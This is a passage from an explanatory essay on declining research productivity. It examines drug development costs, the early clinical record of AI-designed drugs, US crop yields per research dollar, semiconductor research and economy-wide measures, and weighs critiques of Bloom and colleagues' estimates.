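Scannell and his colleagues thought competition from old drugs did more to raise costs than the depletion of easy discoveries, the idea behind Thorstad's fishing pond. They argue that a successful drug lowers the value of the remaining discoveries without making them harder to find. The number of possible chemical compounds is practically infinite, and Scannell says there also appear to be plenty of targets that no drug yet exploits.

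Scannell and Bosley add that the "low-hanging fruit" explanation may underestimate how difficult the early discoveries were. They also say it risks being circular if the only evidence that the remaining discoveries are harder is that research has become expensive.

Still, some of the best grounds for challenging the 2012 ranking come from Scannell's later work. Scannell and Bosley call models with high predictive validity "what may be an important kind of fruit". On this view, researchers have used up many of the diseases for which they could easily tell whether a drug would work, though they haven't run out of molecules or targets. This is much closer to Thorstad's view than the 2012 ranking is.

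The move to harder diseases can be read the same way. Cheap generics may have pushed companies towards Alzheimer's, but generics are not why Alzheimer's drugs fail. If the disease had been easy to treat, those companies would have found good drugs and faced little competition.

New products in other technologies also normally have to beat existing ones. Chip makers have to beat the previous chip, and economists count the growing effort this takes as falling research productivity. But a slightly better pill may not displace one that costs a tenth as much, while a slightly better chip still sells. Competition from old drugs therefore probably exaggerates the decline compared with other fields. Still, the case that exhausted opportunities matter much less than this competition looks weak once those opportunities include diseases with good tests.

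### AI-designed drugs in trials

AI's effect on drug development is a new test of these explanations, because so far AI has sped up the search for molecules much more than the testing of drugs in people. If finding molecules were the main constraint, costs should be falling and success rates rising. As of late 2026, AI had shortened some early work but had not measurably lowered the cost of an approved drug or clearly raised the success rate in trials that test whether drugs work.

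The FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed with AI as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). A conference analysis reported by the AI vendor IntuitionLabs counted 117 AI-enabled drugs in human trials. Of these, 60 had completed Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, and only 8 had completed Phase 2, which looks for signs that the drug works.

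The most widely quoted success rates for AI-discovered molecules come from a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues. Dubach notes in *AI can now design drugs in seconds* that they found 80 to 90 percent of these molecules succeeded in Phase 1, compared with 40 to 65 percent historically. This suggests that AI is good at designing molecules that people can tolerate and absorb.

The Phase 2 rate was about 40 percent, and reports disagree on whether that is an improvement. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) calls it comparable to that of conventional drugs. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* compares it with an industry average of 29 percent. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a rate of 45 percent against the same average but warns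 that the data are limited.

BioSpace's figures come from the data company PitchBook, which noted that AI-focused biotechs had completed only ten trials. Even if all ten were Phase 2 trials, ordinary drugs with a 29 percent success rate would succeed in four or more of them about a third of the time. PitchBook expects the gains to last and thinks the overall chance of success could rise from about 8 percent to 18 percent. Companies would then need fewer than half as many candidates per approval, which, at the same cost per candidate, would reverse little more than one of the six halvings.

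Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Getting from the target to a candidate for preclinical development took 18 months. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) gives three to four years for the same step with traditional methods. Lung function improved in an early Phase 2 trial with 71 patients.

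Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial began in September 2026 and should run until the end of 2029, with 320 patients each treated for a year. Insilico started exploring the approach in 2019, according to Hindustan Times' *An AI revolution in drugmaking is under way*. The project saved about two years at the beginning, but will have taken about a decade by the end of Phase 3. Drugs now in late trials were developed with the AI of several years ago, so their results are poor evidence about what the models of 2026 can do.

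Faster early work could save only a little, for the same reason. Even if AI made everything before the first human test free, but the drug candidates were no better, PhRMA members' research costs would fall by less than 15 percent. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) quotes the investor Bijan Salehizadeh, who says the biggest costs are in Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials. Salehizadeh blames contractors, inefficiency and regulation for inflating these costs, and doubts that AI will soon take over the hard parts, such as enrolling patients at hundreds of sites.

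The candidate closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill. Takeda based its application on trials with nearly 3,000 patients and expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027. In a direct comparison with Sotyktu, an existing pill that acts on the same protein, more than 35 percent of patients taking zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks. That was over 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*.

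This is a substantial improvement in a molecule, but it is weak evidence that AI can pick new targets, because Sotyktu had already shown that the target works. Zasocitinib may not even count as an AI-discovered drug, because its developer, Nimbus, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. The pill will also compete with more than Sotyktu. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) describes two other rivals, one of which the FDA has already approved.

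Other candidates have failed. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug got no further than an early trial.

*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review in Nature Reviews Drug Discovery, calls the clinical impact of AI "disappointingly limited". One of its authors writes in the Timmerman Report that more than a million molecules are known to bind to biological targets, but only thousands of drugs are on the market. Finding more such molecules won't help much if researchers still can't tell which ones will help patients. The Nobel laureate Michael Levitt made a similar point at a conference in Shanghai, saying that there are good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of patients, according to City News Service.

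These results fit Scannell's argument about predictive validity, though they don't prove it. AI might still improve prediction itself, but it would need better biological data. Scannell doubts that the laboratory models that have failed to identify good drugs will produce reliable training data.

### Which causes concern the search for ideas

Only some of these causes make ideas harder to find. The others lie in markets, regulation or management.

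| Cause | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exhausted targets | Search for ideas | The remaining discoveries take more work |
| Loss of predictive tests | Search for ideas | Researchers find it harder to tell good candidates from bad ones |
| Competition from old drugs | Markets | A new drug is worth less, even if it is no harder to find |
| Move to harder diseases | Markets and search | Generics push companies there, but the science makes the drugs fail |
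| Stricter regulators | Regulation | The same drug needs more evidence |
| Overspending | Management | Companies pay for work that adds little |
| Reliance on molecular biology and mass screening | Management, partly search | Companies chose these methods, but some better ones had been used up or become unethical |

None of the four causes in the 2012 paper is mainly about ideas running out. The strongest case that ideas are getting harder to find rests on the loss of predictive tests and the move to harder diseases, but nobody can yet quantify either reliably.

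The estimated rate of decline depends heavily on how the rise in cost is divided among its causes. Suppose markets, regulation and management together made each drug ten times as expensive. A harder search would then account for the remaining eightfold rise, which means research productivity in the narrower sense would have halved three times in sixty years, or once every 20 years. That is about half the rate of decline in Eroom's law.

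## Measuring crop yield growth per research dollar

Crop yields are easier to compare across decades than drug approvals, because a bushel of corn in 2009 is much the same as a bushel in 1969, while two new drugs can differ greatly in what they do for patients. Bloom and colleagues followed four American crops (corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat) from 1969 to 2009. When they counted only research on better seeds, research productivity fell for all four crops. When they also counted research on protecting crops, productivity fell for three but rose for cotton.

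Yields also depend on the weather, on fertilizer and on which land farmers plant. Research can take decades to reach the field, so it isn't obvious which years' spending to compare with which years' harvests.

### How the series is built

Bloom and colleagues start with the average national yield of each crop per acre planted, from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). Yields vary from year to year, and a drought or a pest outbreak lowers them much more than a good summer raises them. The researchers therefore draw a smooth curve through the data with a Hodrick-Prescott filter, a standard method for separating a trend from short swings. They measure research output in a given year as the average annual growth of that curve over the next five years. If the curve rises from 100 bushels to 107.7 in five years, output is 1.5 percent a year, which is about the average for the four crops since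 1960.

Research effort is public and private spending on the crop in the United States, divided by the wage of skilled workers. Bloom and colleagues use two definitions of the relevant research:

- The narrow one covers only seeds. It includes crossbreeding and genetic modification, whether the aim is a higher yield or resistance to insects and herbicides.
- The wider one adds crop protection and maintenance, such as new herbicides and pesticides.

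Both leave out research on farm machinery, farm management and what happens after the harvest.

The figures for single crops are less certain than the totals because, for private companies, the economists combined a USDA series on overall spending with several other studies' estimates of how that spending was divided among crops. The smoothing is also imperfect. The last five-year window, from 2009 to 2014, includes the severe drought of 2012, so growth at the end of the series may look slower than it was.

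### What happened to the four crops

The half-lives in this table follow from the 40-year changes.

| Crop | Research counted | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity | Average change per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | Seeds only | 23.0-fold | Fell 52.2-fold | −9.9% | 7 years |
| Corn | Seeds and crop protection | 5.3-fold | Fell 12.0-fold | −6.2% | 11 years |
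| Soybeans | Seeds only | 23.4-fold | Fell 18.7-fold | −7.3% | 9 years |
| Soybeans | Seeds and crop protection | 7.3-fold | Fell 5.8-fold | −4.4% | 16 years |
| Cotton | Seeds only | 10.6-fold | Fell 3.8-fold | −3.4% | 21 years |
| Cotton | Seeds and crop protection | 1.7-fold | Rose 1.7-fold | +1.3% | None |
| Wheat | Seeds only | 6.1-fold | Fell 11.7-fold | −6.1% | 11 years |
| Wheat | Seeds and crop protection | 2.0-fold | Fell 3.8-fold | −3.3% | 21 years |

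Research productivity fell most steeply for corn. Research effort rose 23-fold, which would have reduced productivity 23-fold if yield growth had stayed the same. Productivity actually fell 52-fold, so yield growth must have dropped by a factor of about 2.3 (52.2 ÷ 23.0). The wider definition of research effort also gives about 2.3 (12.0 ÷ 5.3), because the yields are the same. A 52-fold fall is 5.7 halvings, of which rising effort accounts for 4.5 and slower yield growth for 1.2.

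For soybeans, research effort rose 23.4-fold but research productivity fell only 18.7-fold, so yield growth increased by about a quarter. To keep productivity from falling, yields would have had to grow 23 times as fast as in 1969. If the 1969 rate had been 1 percent a year, that would mean 23 percent a year, or a doubling of the harvest about every three years.

Breeding could not keep that up for long. Once companies and governments had raised spending this much, a large fall in the ratio was practically certain, and its size reflects how much they chose to spend as well as how hard the work had become. Bloom and colleagues similarly suggest that research productivity in chips may have fallen so quickly because effort rose so quickly. They also tried adjusting for researchers duplicating one another's work, by raising effort to the power of three-quarters. Corn's 23-fold rise in effort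 then counts as about 10.5-fold, and the fall in research productivity shrinks from 52-fold to about 24-fold.

The definition of research matters even more than duplication. Adding crop protection cuts the rise in corn research from 23-fold to 5.3-fold. Unless protection research shrank after 1969, it must have been at least four times the size of seed research that year, so the 23-fold rise in seed research started from a small base. The wider definition also matches the output better, because yields are measured after pest losses. Under that definition, research productivity halves every 11 to 21 years for the three crops where it declined, compared with roughly every nine years for drugs per inflation-adjusted dollar.

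The economist Matt Clancy points out that corn and soybeans follow the same pattern as computer chips, with far more research but no matching increase in growth, while research on cotton and wheat stayed roughly constant for long periods. Cotton and wheat are a fairer test in one respect, because a large increase in funding can't explain their results. Yield growth rose by a factor of about 2.8 for cotton but fell by a factor of about 1.9 for wheat.

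Yield growth per research dollar has fallen, but it is less clear whether yield growth itself is slowing. Breakthrough Journal's *Are U.S. Crop Yields Declining?* describes growth across the four crops as fairly constant over 60 years, with yields up two- to threefold, although growth has slowed for corn. Choices' *A Slowdown in US Crop Yield Growth* examines corn, soybeans and wheat since 1900 and argues that simple statistical tests can detect a change in the trend sooner than government forecasts do.

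### Productivity of the whole farm sector

Farmers can raise yields by using more fertilizer, without any progress from research. Total factor productivity accounts for this by counting fertilizer as an input. Bloom and colleagues added results for the whole farm sector, using this measure, in the 2020 version of their study. Research productivity fell 3.9-fold counting American research and 5.2-fold counting research worldwide. Both declines are much smaller than the one for corn seeds.

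Almost all the long-run growth in American farm output has come from productivity. *The Drivers of U.S. Agricultural Productivity Growth*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, estimates that output grew 1.58 percent a year from 1910 to 2007, while inputs grew only 0.16 percent a year. Productivity growth accounts for the remaining 1.42 percentage points.

That growth was uneven. In *Unpacking the Agricultural Black Box*, the agricultural economists Pardey and Alston (2021) found a surge in farm productivity in the middle of the century and then a substantial slowdown, about 20 years after the same pattern in industry. They examined three related explanations: the path of past research spending, a wave of progress that came from great clusters of inventions and ended once farmers had adopted them, and a one-time transformation of farming that was largely complete by 1980. In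 a later summary, Pardey and Alston (2022) call the slower growth "a new normal" and expect that even sustaining it will be difficult.

Total factor productivity can understate the benefits of private research. Official estimates adjust for the quality of what farmers buy (Ortiz-Bobea, Chambers and colleagues, 2024, *Large increases in public R&D investment are needed to avoid declines*). When a company develops a better seed and charges more for it, the improvement therefore counts largely as extra input rather than productivity. If the data behind the 3.9-fold fall are adjusted the same way, they include private research in the effort but miss much of what it achieved in the output. This would exaggerate the decline, because private research has grown much faster than public research.

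### Harvests that depend on research from decades ago

The most detailed objection to the crop series comes from the same two agricultural economists, Alston and Pardey, in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* (2022). They accept that productivity growth per unit of research has fallen, but they deny that this shows researchers becoming less productive, because the calculation treats the effects of research as almost immediate and permanent.

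Farm research does neither. Breeders spend years crossing and testing plants, seed companies need time to multiply the seed, and farmers take it up gradually. Later the variety loses its value, because pests adapt to it or a better one comes along. Agricultural economists usually represent this with two equations:

productivity = constant × (knowledge stock)^elasticity

knowledge stock = weighted sum of past years' research spending

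The weights start near zero, rise for years and then decline. One widely used version spreads the effect of a year's research over 35 years and another over 50. Ortiz-Bobea and colleagues estimate that the effect of American public research peaks around the 30th year. Their elasticity is about 0.5, so a 1 percent gain in productivity requires a 2 percent larger knowledge stock. Estimates from other studies of public research are closer to 0.3.

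The exact lag is hard to estimate because spending and productivity both rose through most of the century, and any two rising series will appear related. Alston and Pardey admit that quite different lag patterns fit the data and give similar estimates, so they use the documented histories of particular technologies to choose among them. But they report that a model in which research has immediate and permanent effects fails a basic test, since more research appeared to reduce productivity when Wang and colleagues fitted the model to American data.

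The long lag between research and its effect on productivity could also explain the slowdown. Growth in public spending on farm research began to slow in 1970, and spending stagnated around 2000. If research has its peak effect after 30 years, the slower spending growth of the 1970s would show up in productivity around the turn of the century. Ortiz-Bobea and colleagues' model reproduces the recent slowdown without any change in how effective research is. An essay on American agriculture in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* also lists stagnating research budgets as a possible cause, along with a general tendency for innovation to get harder.

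This makes the slower growth less worrying as a sign of exhausted ideas, but sustaining growth still requires ever more research. Suppose spending has grown by 3 percent a year for a long time and the elasticity is 0.5. The knowledge stock then also grows by 3 percent a year, and productivity by 1.5 percent. Over 40 years, spending rises 3.3-fold while productivity growth stays the same, so growth per unit of research falls 3.3-fold. This fall comes from the model's structure, without any change in the researchers, and is close to the 3.9-fold fall for the farm sector.

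If spending stops growing, the model's knowledge stock levels off once new research only replaces what has become obsolete, and productivity stops rising. Alston and Pardey stress this implication. In Jones's model, where a positive β makes each researcher contribute less as technology improves, constant effort keeps raising productivity, but by ever smaller percentages. Both camps agree that steady growth takes more and more research, but they disagree about why.

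### Counting wheat varieties

Alston and Pardey also tried to measure the output of wheat breeders directly, by counting new varieties. American farmers planted 33 named varieties of wheat in 1919 and 186 in 2019, on far less land. The number of new varieties rose from about four a year in the first decade of the data to about 70 a year by the mid-2010s, and applications for legal protection of new varieties rose similarly.

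They compare this output with three measures of input. The number of wheat-breeding scientists has stayed around 200 since 1970. Annual spending on wheat breeding rose from under $100 million in the early 1970s to about $135 million in the late 2010s, in 2019 prices. They prefer the third measure, the knowledge stock, which accounts for the lag and grew from $22 million in 1970 to $106 million in 2017. New varieties per dollar of knowledge stock declined until the early 1990s, then held steady and later rose.

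The lag is not what makes the difference here. In fact it counts against them. If yield growth is the output, as it is for Bloom and colleagues, the fall in wheat's research productivity depends on the input:

| Measure of wheat research | Rise in research | Implied fall in yield growth per unit of research |
|---|---|---|
| Number of wheat-breeding scientists | Roughly none | 1.9-fold |
| Bloom and colleagues, seeds and crop protection | 2.0-fold | 3.8-fold |
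| Lagged knowledge stock | 4.8-fold | About 9-fold |
| Bloom and colleagues, seeds only | 6.1-fold | 11.7-fold |

The comparison is rough because the periods differ by a few years. But with the measure of research input that Alston and Pardey consider best, research productivity falls almost as much as in the estimate they object to. Their more favourable result comes from measuring output by the number of crop varieties instead of yield growth.

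A new crop variety, like a patent, can be a large advance or a trivial one. The number of new varieties per year more than doubled between the mid-1980s and the mid-2010s, but yield growth did not speed up to match. Fort and colleagues found the same pattern in their patent data, with more inventions per dollar but less growth. Alston and Pardey would reply that many of the new varieties were needed just to maintain yields, or to suit local conditions that a single national variety would not.

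### Research that only prevents losses

Pests and plant diseases evolve, so a resistant variety doesn't stay resistant. *Maintenance research* develops replacements. It can be very valuable and still add nothing to measured yield growth, because it prevents losses. Alston and Pardey cite work by the economic historians Olmstead and Rhode on an earlier period, when American wheat farming moved north and west into harsher country while its pests and diseases evolved. Farmers in those years needed a steady supply of new varieties just to keep yields flat.

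The average wheat variety in American fields was 36.4 years old in 1919, 16.0 in 1960 and 9.3 in 2019. This faster turnover suggests that maintenance is a large part of breeding, though it could also mean that breeders are releasing real improvements faster.

Maintenance research could explain the decline only if the losses it prevents have grown enormously. Suppose that corn yields grew by 3 percent a year at the start of the series and 1.3 percent at the end, roughly the slowdown that the figures imply, and that without maintenance research they would have lost 1 percent a year throughout. Research then contributed 4 percent a year at the start and 2.3 percent at the end. Counting the prevented losses reduces the fall in corn's research productivity on the wider definition from 12-fold to about 9-fold.

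For maintenance to explain the whole decline, research would have to contribute 5.3 times as much at the end as at the start, or about 21 percent a year. Nearly 20 points of that would be prevented losses. Pests are a serious problem, but nobody thinks that if breeders stopped work, American corn would lose a fifth of its remaining yield every year. Maintenance probably explains some of the decline in every crop, but most of it only where research effort rose little, as it did for wheat under the wider definition.

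### Weather, farm practice and land

Smoothing removes the effect of an occasional bad summer but not of a trend in the climate. Rizzo, Monzon and colleagues (2022), in *Climate and agronomy, not genetics, underpin recent maize yield gains*, tried to separate the causes of yield growth using reports from about 3,000 irrigated corn fields a year in Nebraska from 2005 to 2018. They used weather records and a crop model to estimate how much yields would have risen from the weather alone. Then they estimated the effect of changes in farm practice and attributed the rest of the gain to better genetics.

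Yields rose by 186 kilograms per hectare a year, about 1.4 percent of the average yield. The weather accounted for 48 percent of this increase, because cooler conditions gave the grain longer to fill. Farm practice contributed 39 percent, mostly through heavier use of nitrogen fertilizer and denser planting. Genetics contributed the other 13 percent, which amounts to yield growth of 0.17 percent a year.

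Researchers had earlier estimated genetic progress at 0.6 to 0.8 percent a year by planting old and new hybrids side by side. Rizzo and colleagues consider this comparison unfair to the old hybrids, which breeders had selected for the soils, climate and farming methods of their time. But Rizzo's method has weaknesses too. An error in either of the other two estimates ends up in the genetic share. The team also credits denser planting to farmers, although farmers could plant more densely partly because breeders had developed corn that tolerates crowding. And irrigated fields cannot show the benefit of drought tolerance. Messina and colleagues credit genetics with higher yields both when water was plentiful and during drought, according to Science Societies, the joint website of American agronomy, crop and soil science associations.

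If the Nebraska estimate is roughly right, seed research produced only about an eighth of measured yield growth, while the narrow definition credits it with all of that growth. Correcting for this would lower research productivity in every year, but it would change the trend only if the genetic share of yield growth had changed. If that share was larger in 1969 than later, seed research productivity fell by more than 52-fold, and if it was smaller, productivity fell by less.

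Warming could have the opposite effect and hide progress that research made. Ortiz-Bobea and colleagues concluded in 2021 that human-caused climate change has slowed the growth of farm productivity worldwide. They later estimated that it had lowered U.S. farm productivity by about 5.6 percent as of 2025 in a middle scenario, with a range from an 11.2 percent loss to a 0.2 percent gain. Even if the whole 5.6 percent loss had fallen within the 40 years of the crop series, it would have lowered annual growth by only about 0.14 percentage points, which is too little to explain much of a 12-fold decline.

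Changes in which land is planted can also distort yields. American farmers planted 88.3 million acres of wheat in 1981 and 45.5 million in 2019, while the harvest shrank by 31 percent, so output per planted acre rose by about 35 percent. Farmers tend to give up their worst wheat land first. If the abandoned land had yielded a fifth less than the rest, dropping it would have raised the average by about 11 percent without any research, which is roughly a third of the gain. Correcting for land would therefore probably make the decline in research productivity steeper for wheat. When high prices lead farmers to plant a crop on poorer land, the correction makes the decline less steep.

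None of these influences comes close to cancelling the fall for corn or soybeans. They matter much more for wheat and cotton, where yield growth and research effort changed by similar amounts.

### Why returns on farm research can stay high

Economists who evaluate farm research usually report its *internal rate of return*, the interest rate at which the eventual benefits would just cover the cost. One might expect this rate to fall if research were becoming less productive. *Are Agricultural R&D Returns Declining and Development Dependent?* (Rao, Hurley and Pardey, 2016) compiles 2,827 evaluations from 492 studies around the world. At first sight, the rate had fallen, from a median of 49.5 percent a year in studies published between 1959 and 1972 to 25.4 percent in those published between 2006 and 2015.

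Later studies also used different methods from earlier ones and evaluated different kinds of research. When Rao and colleagues adjusted for these differences, using the 1,745 estimates with enough detail, they found no significant trend. The published version (Rao and colleagues, 2019) concludes that returns are "as high as ever". The working paper is more cautious about the statistics, because a simpler model gave different estimates for the effect of time and because failing to find a trend doesn't show that there isn't one.

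Alston and Pardey treat these returns as evidence against a decline in research productivity. But returns can hold steady while research productivity falls, because they also depend on how much a percentage gain in yield is worth. Suppose a country grows $10 billion of corn a year, and raising yields by 1 percent takes 100 researchers, who together cost $10 million. The gain is worth $100 million a year. A generation later, the harvest is worth $40 billion after inflation, and another 1 percent takes 400 researchers, who together cost $40 million. This gain is worth $400 million a year. Research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its old level, but each dollar of research still brings in $10 a year.

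In November 2026, USDA forecast an American corn crop of 15.9 billion bushels. Corn futures had fallen to roughly $4.40 a bushel that day, and at that price one percent of the crop is worth about $700 million a year before farmers' extra costs.

A bigger harvest can't be the full explanation, since yields of the four crops only about doubled between 1960 and 2015. Maintenance research is also part of it, because an evaluation can count the losses this research prevents as a benefit, but yield growth doesn't include them.

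The rate of return is also not very sensitive to the size of the payoff when benefits arrive late. A dollar that brings in $1,000 after 30 years earns 25.9 percent a year, and one that brings in only a tenth as much still earns 16.6 percent. The median rate of return roughly halved, from 49.5 to 25.4 percent, but for a single payoff after ten years, that means each dollar brought in just over a sixth as much. So although high returns are a good reason to keep funding farm research, they are poor evidence that a given number of researchers can still deliver the same growth.

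### Yields and research funding in 2025 and 2026

American corn yields reached a record 186.5 bushels per acre in 2025 (Bloomberg, *Corn Drops Most Since 2023 as USDA Unexpectedly Raises US Yield*, 2026). USDA's November forecast for 2026 was 179.6 bushels for corn and 53.3 for soybeans (Tenney, *November WASDE*, 2026). The drop in corn is 3.7 percent, or about two and a half years of progress at the long-run pace, and it followed a year of mostly favourable weather. We can't tell from a single harvest whether the trend is slowing.

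The data may also be getting worse. Farmers are answering fewer of the surveys behind USDA's figures and complaining about their accuracy, according to Bloomberg's *Corn Soars After USDA Cuts American Yield in Another Surprise*.

Public spending on farm research in the United States grew by only 0.5 percent a year from 1970 to 2020, when it was about $5 billion, and it fell over the last decade of that period. More cuts followed in 2025. In *Scientists Shielding Farming From Climate Change Need More Public Funding* (2025), scientists told the Associated Press about halted field trials and eliminated postdoctoral positions. A scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, quoted by the Associated Press, says China now spends almost twice as much as the United States on farm research and has increased its spending fivefold since 2000.

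Ortiz-Bobea and colleagues calculated that offsetting the damage from climate change by 2050 would require public research spending to grow by 5.2 to 7.8 percent a year from 2021, at an extra cost of $208 billion to $434 billion. Spending grew at a comparable pace after the two world wars. Stanford's Center on Food Security and the Environment reports an alternative from the published version of the study, which is adding a fixed $2.2 billion to $3.8 billion a year to current spending, or $66 billion to $114 billion over 30 years. This costs less because more of the money is spent early, and research from the 2040s would have little time to affect harvests by 2050. Either plan would only stop productivity from falling, and growth at the historical rate would cost more.

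With lags this long, the harvests of 2026 depend heavily on research from the 1990s, and the full effect of the 2025 cuts would not appear until the 2050s. In the meantime, dividing current yield growth by current spending will make American farm research look more productive, because the cuts reduce spending well before they have their full effect on yields.

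## Checking whether drugs and crops are typical of research

Research on drugs and crops could look less productive than other research because of problems specific to those fields. A new drug counts only once regulators approve it, and pests undo some of what plant breeders achieve. Bloom and colleagues calculated research productivity for computer chips, which have neither problem, and for companies and a whole economy, where the figures cover many kinds of research at once.

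| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, main estimate | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 10 years |
| Chips, lowest industry-wide estimate | 1971–2014 | 8-fold | 8-fold | 14.5 years |
| Chips, highest industry-wide estimate | 1971–2014 | 26-fold | 26-fold | 9 years |
| Listed companies, growth in sales | Three decades | 3.8-fold | 9.2-fold | 6 years |
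| Listed companies, growth in sales per worker | Three decades | 1.6-fold | 2.5-fold | 15 years |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 13 years |

These half-lives are similar to those for drugs (9 to 20 years, depending on the method) and for the crops whose research productivity fell (7 to 21 years), so by this measure drugs and crops are not outliers. Critics mostly accept that growth per researcher has fallen but dispute whether that shows anything about ideas.

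### Chip density

For chips, Bloom and colleagues added up the research budgets of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers. They assumed that the number of transistors on a chip grows at a constant 35 percent a year. Under that assumption, research productivity falls by the same factor as research effort rises, so the result depends entirely on whose research they counted.

Semiconductors accounted for 75 percent of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8 percent in 2010, so a large part of its later research probably had little to do with transistors. The lowest estimate of growth in research, 8-fold, corrects for this by weighting every company's budget by the share of its patents in semiconductors. The highest, 26-fold, includes all the research of specialized chip companies but gives less weight to conglomerates and memory-chip makers. The estimate for Intel alone is 347-fold, but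 Intel did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the company's own growth.

Semiconductor research also has aims other than density. Clancy's review of the dispute for the OECD reports an objection from Kressel, who contributed to the same volume, that chip makers devote much of their research to aims such as energy efficiency. Counting that work as density research makes the decline in research productivity look too steep.

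An online essay by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, tries to find out how far such corrections could go. It starts from the 8-fold estimate and makes three more assumptions:

- Half of the semiconductor research in 2014 was for uses other than denser chips, such as solar cells and sensors. The rise in effort is then 4-fold.
- The typical chip researcher slipped from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability as the best people moved to software, and therefore has a quarter as many ideas. Effort, adjusted for talent, is then back at its 1971 level.
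- The companies grew old and bureaucratic, which doubled the work needed to get an idea into production. Chip ideas have then become twice as easy to find.

Guzey and colleagues call their own end result, that effort stayed constant, extremely unlikely. They present the exercise as a test of how fragile the 18-fold figure is. The assumption about other uses seems reasonable, but the numbers for talent and bureaucracy are guesses.

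They do have a good point about talent. Dividing budgets by wages adjusts for ability only if pay follows ability, and in research it often doesn't. Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only about a fifth more than the average male graduate. If an industry loses people like that, its output can fall much further than its wage bill. But losing talent would be a cause of the decline in chip research productivity, and the decline would still be real.

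With only the correction for other uses, research productivity in chips fell 4-fold, which gives a half-life of about 21 years. The decline is half as fast as the headline figure implies, but still substantial.

### Companies on the stock market

Case studies may not be typical, so Bloom and colleagues also examined listed American companies from 1980 to 2015. They compared each company's research effort with its growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker, averaged over a decade. Research productivity fell by roughly 9 to 10 percent a year on average.

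Measured by sales, research productivity rose at a minority of companies: 22 percent of the 1,712 with two decades of data, 12 percent of the 469 with three, and 15 percent of the 149 with four. It fell at nearly all the others.

This is their weakest evidence, as they partly acknowledge. A company's sales can grow or shrink for many reasons besides research, and young companies usually grow faster than mature ones. Suppose a company grows by 20 percent a year with 100 researchers, and two decades later by 5 percent a year with 400. Its measured research productivity has fallen 16-fold, but perhaps only because most of the people who wanted its product already own one. The result also depends heavily on the measure of output. Over three decades, research productivity falls 2.5-fold if output is measured by sales per worker and 18-fold if it is measured by employment.

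The sample also excludes decades in which a company shrank, on the grounds that research doesn't cause shrinkage. Bloom and colleagues tested the effect of this exclusion by including those companies and setting any growth below 1 percent to 1 percent. The sales measure then fell by a factor of 7.9 over three decades instead of 9.2, so the exclusion doesn't produce the result.

Research productivity has also fallen outside the United States. Clancy cites work by Boeing and Hünermund, who used the same measures and found that companies in China and Germany need more research than before for the same proportional growth. Miyagawa and Ishikawa found a general decline, with some exceptions, across several countries and industries from 1996 to 2015.

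### New fields and the economy as a whole

Research productivity could fall in every established field without falling overall. Engineers eventually ran out of large improvements to the steam engine, but by then others were working on electric power, and semiconductors and gene editing came later. Griliches considered this possibility when he argued that researchers leave a field as it becomes less productive. Case studies can't rule it out, because only fairly old fields have long records to study.

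Bloom and colleagues answer with an extreme case in which nobody can improve an existing product, so all growth comes from inventing new kinds of product. If research productivity were constant, the 23-fold increase in researchers between the 1930s and the 2000s would have produced 23 times the growth. Instead, growth in American total factor productivity fell by almost half, so the new fields that opened did not make up for the decline in the old ones.

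They mention that researchers looking for new products may have remained as productive as ever, with their number unchanged, while all the additional researchers went into improving existing products. They consider this unlikely, since nothing explains why a growing economy would never assign more people to the more productive kind of work.

Medicine provides a smaller test of the same idea. Clancy points out that medical research could have stayed productive by moving from antibiotics to chemotherapy to gene therapy. But approved drugs and years of life saved both fell relative to the research behind them, even though both measures cover new kinds of treatment as well as old ones.

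The answer for the whole economy is reliable only if total factor productivity is a good measure of technology, and Guzey and colleagues think it is a terrible one. Total factor productivity fell by about 2 percent in the United States between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose 16 percent, and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. In Italy it was lower in 2019 than in 1970. The measure also misses most of the value of free products. Wikipedia may have lowered measured output by replacing paid encyclopedias.

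These examples show that measured total factor productivity can be badly wrong over a decade or for a single country. A 41-fold fall in research productivity since the 1930s is much harder to explain by measurement error. If measured growth in the 2000s was 1 percent a year, true growth would have had to be 41 percent a year for research productivity to have held steady.

Guzey and colleagues ask readers whether they would rather earn $200,000 without the internet or $100,000 with it. If everyone would take the lower salary, the internet is worth a doubling of income. Spread over thirty years, a doubling adds about 2.3 percentage points of growth a year. Growth would then be 3.3 percent, and research productivity would have fallen about 12-fold instead of 41-fold. The 12-fold figure still understates the fall, because the official figures also missed some of the value of earlier inventions.

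### Percentages or units

Guzey and colleagues' most important objection is to defining an idea as a fixed percentage improvement. One could just as well count the transistors that researchers add to a chip. The number of transistors on a chip was growing about 1.16 million times as fast in 2014 as in 1971, with 18 times the research effort. By that measure, research productivity in chips rose about 64,000-fold.

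Both results describe the same chips and the same researchers. The two measures are related by a simple equation:

units added per researcher = percentage growth per researcher × current level

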